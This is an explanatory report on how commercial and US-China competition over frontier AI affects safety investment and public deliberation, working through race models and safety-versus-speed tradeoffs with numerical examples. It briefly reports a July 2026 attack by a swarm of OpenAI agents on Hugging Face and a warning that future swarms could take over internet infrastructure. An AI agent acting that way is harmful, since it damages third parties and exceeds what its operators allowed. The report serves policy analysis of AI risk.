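# How competition over advanced AI capabilities affects safe development and public deliberation

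## Who is competing over AI capabilities, and what do safety and public deliberation have to do with it?

Competition over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest among companies, and among states, to build or control the most capable systems. It centres on frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. American developers of these models include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are some months behind. Commentators usually call the contest a race, meaning that each developer or state gains from being ahead and therefore values speed. This affects safety because testing and securing an AI system takes time that a developer could spend making the next one more capable. It also affects public deliberation because citizens need time to learn about and debate a question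 before companies or officials settle it.

In late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are both asking for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should deliberately slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training altogether. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for limits on how far superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability, may outstrip people. President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown. He sees AI leadership as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), and he and his allies dismiss the warnings as overblown or self-serving. His government has nevertheless opened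 talks with Beijing. In September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

### Two contests

Companies compete for customers, capital and staff. American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", Amodei wrote in remarks that appear in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Training a frontier model is very expensive, so developers compete for investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest such offering in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

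States want economic and military advantage from AI. China adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything* reports that officials in Beijing believe falling behind would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise, while Americans warn that Chinese AI will erode their technological supremacy. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". An AI system that could improve itself might give its owner a lasting scientific and military lead.

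A delay can affect competition between companies differently from competition between countries. If Anthropic loses six weeks and OpenAI moves ahead of it, Anthropic loses customers, but the United States loses very little because the leading model is still American. If a delay binds every American developer equally, none of them falls behind the others, but the country may lose ground to China. An argument for speed that holds for one company therefore need not hold for the country, or vice versa.

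Each contest intensifies the other, as China's experience in 2024 and 2025 shows. In early 2024 many Chinese companies relied on Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta gives away, and this worried Beijing. One leading Chinese developer told The Wall Street Journal that ten government agencies had called it in a single month to urge it to work on domestic models. Regulators also loosened their rules. At one point each company had to prepare as many as 70,000 questions to test whether its model gave safe answers (in China "safe" includes politically acceptable), but officials simplified the process after executives lobbied against the rules. In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese government then increased its support, and American companies sped up.

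DeepSeek only partly fits this account. Its founder's hedge fund paid for most of its work, and it had received little state funding. So the episode is better evidence that governments react to a company's success than that their pressure produces it.

Rivalry between states and competition between companies also affect each other in Washington. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law that speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The White House expects it to make room for more data centres, which house the computers behind AI. Trump presented the law as a way to compete with China, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Rivalry between states thus makes it easier for companies to build. Companies also give governments reasons to worry about China. Amodei, for example, supports tighter controls on chip exports and says that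 authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that Chinese developers learn from American releases. An American company that hurries to beat another American company may therefore also speed up Chinese developers.

### What safety costs, and who gets the benefit

Safe development takes time, computing power and staff, and sometimes means giving up a release. Before training begins, a developer has to secure the place where it will store the model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, because anyone who copies them has the model. Staff then test whether the trained model can help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon, and whether it pursues aims that nobody gave it. If they find a fault, they change the model or its safeguards and test again. Computers running these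 tests can't be used to train a successor or serve paying customers, and a product earns no revenue while its release is on hold for the results.

In 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that Amodei gave two main reasons, better security for the weights and better alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Smaller research runs continued, which will recover part of the lost time. The company also says that it moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar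 el ritmo*, though UA.News describes the transfer as still under way. It had already held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later estimated that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

These figures come from companies that benefit from looking careful, so it is unclear how far to trust them. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check the new one. Anthropic meanwhile released new models on 22 September and 9 November. Its shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is hard to interpret. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October is better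 evidence, because a false statement there carries legal risk. In it, the company told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. It is reasonable to believe that safety measures put a developer at some competitive disadvantage, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

The developer pays these costs, while much of the benefit goes to other people. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company that released it would bear only a fraction of that loss. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an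 externality, and it usually leads a company to spend less on prevention than it would if it bore the whole loss. Safety research also has an externality, but a beneficial one, because rivals can use a method for free once a company publishes it.

A company does get back some of the benefit of its good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which good practice attracts recruits and sometimes customers, so rivals copy it. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided them, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. This is one executive's account of his own recruiting, and taking more interest in a practice doesn't mean adopting it. He also concedes that a company sets an example most effectively when it leads, and that by leading it speeds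 up the field.

### The same choice as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the problem compactly. In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to take care or cut safety. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B takes care | B cuts safety |
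|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by cutting safety. If B cuts safety, A gets 1 by taking care and 2 by cutting safety. A therefore does better by cutting safety whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both took care. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone, is for both to cut safety.

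The game changes when competitors share a risk, the chance of a disaster that harms all of them, whoever causes it. A developer that cuts safety while its rival takes care still wins the market, but the risk of disaster lowers its payoff, say from 4 to 2.5. If B takes care, A now prefers to take care too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2.5. If B cuts safety, A still prefers to cut it, for a payoff of 2 rather than 1. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be careful. It has two equilibria, one where both take care and one where both cut safety, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

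If *p* is the probability that B takes care, A can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from taking care and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from cutting corners. Taking care is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. With these numbers, a developer that thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to take care will still cut corners.

Changing only the 4 is a simplification, because a disaster that harms everybody would lower other payoffs too. Subtracting 1.5 from both players' payoffs whenever either cuts corners leaves the result unchanged, including the two-thirds threshold. If a second careless developer doubles the danger, so that cutting corners together lowers each side's payoff by 3 instead of 1.5, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Researchers have built fuller models of such races, with more competitors and unequal leads.

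In the prisoner's dilemma, promises don't work because each side gains by breaking them. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as a legal penalty, will help. In the assurance game, good information about a rival may be enough. OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards fits the assurance game. Paul Triolo, a former US government analyst, made a similar point about states, telling The Wall Street Journal that neither side can trust the other to observe limits on advanced AI.

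Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts. A leader who thinks the warnings are overblown would put a 4 in the table where Amodei would put 2.5 or less, so the two can face the same rival and rationally reach opposite conclusions.

### What public deliberation adds

Nobody in the table represents the public. Amodei says society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for "the necessary public deliberations". Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Neither statement specifies how society would do this, and public input can mean several different things.

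Public deliberation is a process in which citizens learn about a question, hear opposing views, discuss it and reach considered judgements. Its best-known form is the citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery to resemble the population. An opinion poll also seeks a representative group, but it records what people think whether or not they have encountered the subject before. In a consultation, a public body invites comments on a proposal. Respondents select themselves, are often organisations with staff for the purpose, and need not listen to one another. In lobbying, an interested party tries to move a decision its own way, as the Chinese executives did with the test questions.

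Elections carry more authority than any of these because they can remove the people in charge, but they don't show clearly which policies voters want. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in the November 2026 American midterms. That answer could have come from people who resented a nearby data centre or from people who feared losing control of superintelligence. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but their AI policy remained unclear weeks later.

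One reason to consult the public about frontier AI is that the people a failure would hurt have no say in when a model is trained and released. A few executives decide that, sometimes with officials looking on. Most of the people at risk do not live in the United States or China, and Kumari points out that their countries may have to work within systems that others designed. Delay also hurts people who have no say, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI might speed up. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Citizens who deliberated might therefore ask for some uses of AI to be developed faster and others more slowly.

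Competition can also reduce the public's opportunities to object. The December permitting law shortens the time for challenging projects on environmental grounds and limits who can sue, which may leave some communities with fewer ways to stop a project they oppose. It also addresses one public concern by requiring new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or build their own supply.

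In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AI models, by contrast, went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, he writes. A citizens' assembly commonly takes months, meeting over several weekends, and one frontier developer's lead over the next lasts about as long.

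## Why would competition make a developer spend less on safety?

A developer that spends a month on safety may give a rival that month to catch up or pull ahead. The payoff table above shows this tradeoff, but it treats safety as all or nothing and leaves out the number of rivals and how capable they are. Economists and political scientists have built models in which each competitor chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. The pressure to cut safety is strong in some of these models and disappears in others.

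### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams competing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Several later papers build on this model.

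A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the more capability matters relative to risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution adds one point to its score. If µ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than three points on average, so the extra point rarely changes the winner. But if µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

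Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if it was going to win anyway, it is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

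*s* = µ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams mean less safety because a team's carelessness only harms it if it wins, and a team with many rivals seldom wins. Enmity between teams also lowers safety. Safety rises when skill matters more in determining which team wins.

Enmity between companies may be well below 1, meaning that a company would much prefer a rival's success to a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, suggests this could be because coming first isn't a large advantage or because a disaster would damage the wider economy.

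### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If every team knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. In both cases *s* is again capped at 1.

Two teams might, for example, have an enmity of 1, a µ of 2, and capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of 2/(1 × 2) = 1 and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses 1.5/2 = 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead, 0.3, because any more would let its rival overtake it. The chance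 of disaster then rises to 70%.

If the weaker team's capability is lowered to 0.2, a leader that knows this has a lead of 1.3 and can be completely safe, while a leader that knows only its own capability still chooses a safety level of 0.75. So information about a rival reduces the danger when the teams are far apart in capability and increases it when they are close.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

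| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same with five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows what µ or *e* is for real developers. Adding teams also sometimes lowers the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers it slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

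The danger of public information also depends on the assumption that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where the e here is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.3. If *m* is 1, it wins 57% of the time, so cutting safety to get ahead buys little. If *m* is 6, it wins 86% of the time, and if *m* is 20, it nearly always wins.

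In the paper's numerical example, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer because close rivals have less reason to cut safety when luck may decide the race, and states that are far apart still learn that they needn't compete so hard.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how both secrecy and information about a rival can drive a race. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately expected them to have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had about 40 missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy had led it to race against a rival that was behind. In contrast, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone how close the two countries were. The United States rushed to launch its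 own satellite, and succeeded within four months, after a failed attempt in December. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

Amodei estimates that frontier AI developers are only a few months apart, and publicity could do harm when rivals are this close. It is much less clear whether a lead of a few months decides anything. The effect of publicity also depends on what is disclosed. In both models, teams learn how *capable* their rivals are. OpenAI complained that it doesn't know how *careful* other developers are, and knowing that can help in an assurance game. An outside assessor could in principle confirm that a developer had carried out its safety tests without telling rivals how well its model did on anything else.

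### The same resources divided among more firms

A developer with limited resources has to divide them between speed and safety, but with more money it can spend more on safety without slowing down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this tradeoff for firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if someone builds AGI.

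A much simpler game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Firms split 120 units equally, and each can spend its share on speed or safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and each unit the winner spent on safety adds one sixtieth to the chance that its AGI is safe. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others. Every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster.

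With two firms, each spends 12 of its 60 units on speed and 48 on safety in equilibrium. The AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each firm's expected payoff is 20. With three firms, each has 40 units and spends 10 on speed and 30 on safety. Total spending on speed rises from 24 to 30, and the chance of safety falls to 50%. The chance of safety falls because the winner has a smaller budget and spends a smaller share of it on safety, since each firm is less likely to win and benefit from that safety.

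Each of the three firms now has an expected payoff of about −33, so they would all be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm stops spending on speed and the other two carry on as before, it still faces a 50% chance of disaster and has no chance of winning. Its expected payoff would drop to −50, so it keeps racing.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a critical market size above which firms race to build AGI even though they expect to lose by it, whereas in smaller markets they expect to gain. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of when to invest, and calls the conditions under which firms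 race at an expected loss the "suicide region". An executive can therefore rationally build AGI while believing it is likely to do more harm than good, although an executive who doesn't believe the warnings could behave the same way.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on conditional risk reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because, according to UChicago Harris, developers can fund safety alongside capability. Above the critical size, more resources make AGI more dangerous, probably because firms that expect it to go badly are racing mainly to avoid losing to someone else, so they spend the extra resources on racing. The three-firm example can't reproduce this reversal because it leaves out time.

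This matters for policies such as limiting access to computing power. A limit would slow AGI development, but in a market with few firms it might leave each one with too little to spend on safety. The paper suggests that governments might combine fewer competitors with more support for those that remain. That would also concentrate a powerful technology in fewer hands, a drawback that a model of speed and safety doesn't include.

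New competitors don't always draw on a fixed pool of resources, because they often bring new investors, though they still compete for the same chips and researchers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that each additional lab brings its own hazard. Labs may then put a smaller share of computing power into research as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's calibrated cases.

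### When safer technology leads to greater risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) explain in *Safety Not Guaranteed* why better safety methods don't always help in a race. In their model, two states decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait, and which version to deploy. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. If researchers make the more capable version safer, a state that had rejected it as too dangerous may start using it, a response called risk compensation.

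Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version, with a 60% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster, or a bold version, with an 80% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. (The numbers are again invented.) The state values only a win without a disaster. The cautious version achieves that 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9) and the bold one 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6), so the state chooses the cautious version. Researchers then halve the bold version's risk to 20%. It now succeeds 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the state switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 20%. If they had reduced the bold version's risk to 5%, the state would also have switched, but the chance of disaster would have fallen from 10% to 5%.

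A small improvement in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy a technology that is still dangerous, while a large improvement can reduce it. Stafford and colleagues find that improvements are more likely to reduce risk when rivals are more hostile to each other. Bitter rivals need less encouragement to deploy the dangerous version, and once they are using it, any improvement makes it less dangerous. Among friendlier rivals, a safety method has to be more effective before it reduces the overall risk. A developer that publishes a safety method therefore can't assume that its rivals will use it to become safer instead of faster, though this isn't a reason to stop doing safety research.

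### Would these results survive in a more realistic race?

In all of these models the winner gets a large prize, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the first country to build AGI may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. If a lead is temporary or rivals can copy it, a developer has less to lose by falling behind and less reason to cut safety.

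Gan tries to measure how much the prize makes labs hurry, separately from the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan compares three racing labs with the same labs under a single rule that limits their research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between the two cases. If the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. The contest explains less of the gap when the other motive is removed first, and averaging the two orders gives 65% and 44%, respectively. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so the contest has to account for whatever part of that spending the other motives can't. The percentages are best read as an illustration.

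Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which can also make a race look safer than it is. A system can do damage during testing, whoever is ahead, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's.

The claim that developers must always give up safety to gain speed is harder to defend. For example, a coding agent that does only what its user asked is both safer and more useful than one that also deletes other files. Stafford and colleagues accept that the most advantageous design may also reduce some shared risks. They claim only that significant trade-offs are common enough to study.

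Going slower also doesn't always make development safer, because the benefit depends on what the developer does with the extra time. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using an existing one. A slower lab has learnt more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer running systems that could cause a catastrophe. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been, so delay is worthwhile. If the lab learnt nothing about safety and all the danger came from models in use, delay would only prolong the danger.

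Competitors also differ in how hostile they are to one another. Armstrong and colleagues' teams vary in skill but share the same enmity and the same view of the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile or very weak laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A highly hostile laggard that is fairly close behind is willing to gamble, and the shared risk then falls if it draws level. In Armstrong and colleagues' public race, by contrast, the danger is greatest when the teams are level. Policymakers would be unwise to try to keep a rival behind, or to let it catch up, without knowing which situation applies.

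### Could competition reward safety instead?

Companies that sell AI also compete on trust. A bank that lets an AI agent make payments may pay more for a system it can rely on. A developer with a good record keeps customers after a rival has an accident, and recruits may prefer to work there, as Amodei says they do at Anthropic. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheap to produce, checking that work becomes the scarce and valuable part, so companies that can certify and insure what their systems do should gain an advantage.

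Customers can reward only safety they can see. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first successful AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. An agent that works alone for days is much harder to check. They expect companies will then find it profitable to deploy systems nobody has verified, while the hidden risks fall on everyone else.

Liability could give a developer a reason to pay for some of the safety work that customers don't see. Suppose that extra testing costs a developer $2 billion in delayed revenue and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If the accident would do $500 billion of damage, the testing saves society $5 billion on average. A developer that expects to pay a tenth of the damage saves only $0.5 billion, so it won't do the testing unless the testing also brings in $1.5 billion from customers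 who value safety. If the developer expects to pay more than 40% of the damage, the testing is worthwhile even if no customer notices.

However, 40 per cent of $500 billion is $200 billion, and a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Nobody could sue after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability can still deter unsafe deployment, because the same alignment failures would cause both survivable accidents and existential ones. A firm that can't tell which kind it is risking has to consider the damages it would owe after a survivable one. This seems right for a firm that takes the risk seriously and expects to still exist when damages are due. It is less convincing for a firm that thinks it must win now or disappear, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that industry leaders do describe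 the pursuit of AGI in existential terms.

The rewards of safety would outweigh the rewards of speed only if buyers or insurers could tell a safe system from an unsafe one before an accident, developers had to pay for most of the harm they do to outsiders and had the money to do so, and a good reputation was worth more than a few months' lead. These conditions are easier to meet for ordinary failures that hurt the paying customer, such as an agent losing a company's data, than for a rare disaster that mostly hurts other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives recommendation algorithms as a precedent for harm that mostly falls on others, saying that healthy competition between companies didn't prevent the spread of addictive content that damaged social cohesion.

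## When will rivals hold back without being made to?

In most of the models above, each competitor chooses once and can't react to what the others do. Real developers choose again every few months and watch one another in between. A developer that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't follow, and if both have slowed down, one that speeds up can expect the other to respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when being able to react like this is enough to make profit-seeking firms slow down without government intervention. Their answer depends mainly on how dangerous racing is and how soon each firm can see what the other is doing.

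### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm in the model chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change this speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

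Until then, firm *i* earns profits at the rate

exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ),

where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. The number *α* measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and *β* measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on where both firms are. Tied firms race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If they start slightly past it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far past it, they keep racing. A firm that is behind races until it draws level. A leader may race a little further before stopping to wait for safety or for its rival, but if safety is too far behind, the leader never stops.

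Suppose both firms start at the threshold, and that beyond it disaster occurs at a constant yearly rate, the hazard. Let *r* be 0.08, *α* − *β* be 0.05 and *g* be 0.4. If both firms pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 a year with no risk, so a firm that starts with profits of 1 a year is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.02) = 16.7. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 0.05 a year until a disaster, so the same firm is worth 1/(0.03 + hazard). Each firm is therefore worth more if both pace when the hazard exceeds 0.03, or about 3% a year.

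Firms may race even when restraint would give them a higher joint payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Pacing is an equilibrium here because each firm sees the other's capability at every moment. If one speeds up, the other immediately does the same, so the first never gains a lead and earns only what it would in a joint race. If it would earn more by pacing, it has no reason to speed up.

Racing can be an equilibrium at the same hazard, though. If a leader slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth. If both firms slow down, each gets (1 − *g*)*β* back because its rival takes less business from it, so restraint costs only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *α* is 0.10 and *β* is 0.05, slowing down alone costs six percentage points of growth a year and slowing down together costs three. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two costs are the cutoffs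 between the possible outcomes:

| Yearly hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (below 3%) | 25.0 | 16.7 | Racing only |
| 4% (between 3% and 6%) | 14.3 | 16.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 8% (above 6%) | 9.1 | 16.7 | Pacing only |

At 4% the firms are in an assurance game, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader's rival always races. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then races, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit. It earns 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it doesn't slow down.

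At 8%, a leader slows down even if its rival never will, because the extra period of safety is worth more than the lost growth. A laggard gains no safety by slowing down alone, because the danger comes from the most capable system in the world.

Firms can also wait too long to pause. Suppose they are tied, the hazard is 4%, and they have already passed the threshold. With the numbers above, pausing beats racing only if safety will catch up within about 2.8 years. During a pause the existing systems remain dangerous and profits don't grow, so a longer pause isn't worth it.

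When safety research is faster, a firm gives up less speed by keeping to the threshold. Raising *g* from 0.4 to 0.7 halves the cutoffs, to 1.5% and 3%. This is more hopeful than Stafford and colleagues' finding that better safety methods can tempt a state to deploy something dangerous. But faster safety research doesn't guarantee restraint. If the hazard starts at zero on the threshold and rises steadily beyond it, racing remains an equilibrium when the risk is low enough, no matter how close safety research comes to full speed.

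The model leaves out some obstacles to holding back. In the model, safety advances by itself, so neither firm has to pay for it or can rely on the other to pay. Both firms also know the threshold and the size of the hazard, whereas real executives disagree about the danger. But the firms in the model care only about their own lost profits. Executives who also care about harm to others would slow down at a lower hazard.

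### What happens when firms hide their progress

Developers have internal models that their rivals can't see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know the capability exists. A firm can race in secret for the length of the lag, *L*, and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. When the rival finds out, it races too, but it can't close the gap because the first firm is also going at full speed. The firm that cheated keeps its higher profits until a disaster happens.

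With the numbers above and a hazard of 4%, pacing can last if the lag is no longer than 6.3 years. At 3.1%, just over the lower cutoff, the lag can be no longer than about seven months. These figures assume a slow industry, where profits grow by 5% a year when both firms race. If everything happened ten times as fast, the limits would be about seven and a half months and three weeks, respectively. Above the upper cutoff, the lag doesn't matter, because a firm would keep to the threshold whatever its rival did.

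A developer that delays a release for safety, as Anthropic did with Mythos, therefore gives rivals more reason to suspect a hidden lead unless it tells others what it has. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor working inside a developer, could shorten the lag by tracking internal progress.

Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that knowing a close rival's capability can make a leader cut safety. Teams in their model choose only once, so a team can use what it learns only to work out how cautious it can be and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use the information to respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters the rival. Disclosure therefore looks most useful between firms that already have some expectation that both will hold back, though it may still do harm between close rivals that expect each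 other to race.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden system is harmless until its owner deploys it, which the attack on Hugging Face contradicts.

### Would a state ever choose a moratorium?

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Two other papers deal directly with rival states and reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether fear of a disaster can stop a race.

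*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose once whether to pause or race. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*.

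With two equally capable states, a *W* of 1 and fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to win (0.1 on the paper's scale), a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. Under the paper's formulas, a state that expects its rival to pause will pause too if *C* is above 1.6, but a state that expects its rival to race will pause only if *C* is above 8.9. Between those values, both mutual pausing and mutual racing are equilibria, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region.

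Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives a smaller advantage. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7 instead, the thresholds become 0.8 and 5.9. If one state's lead is slightly larger than the boost a laggard gets from racing (0.2 versus 0.15), the leader pauses whatever its rival does once *C* passes 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing to overtake it until *C* reaches 3.6.

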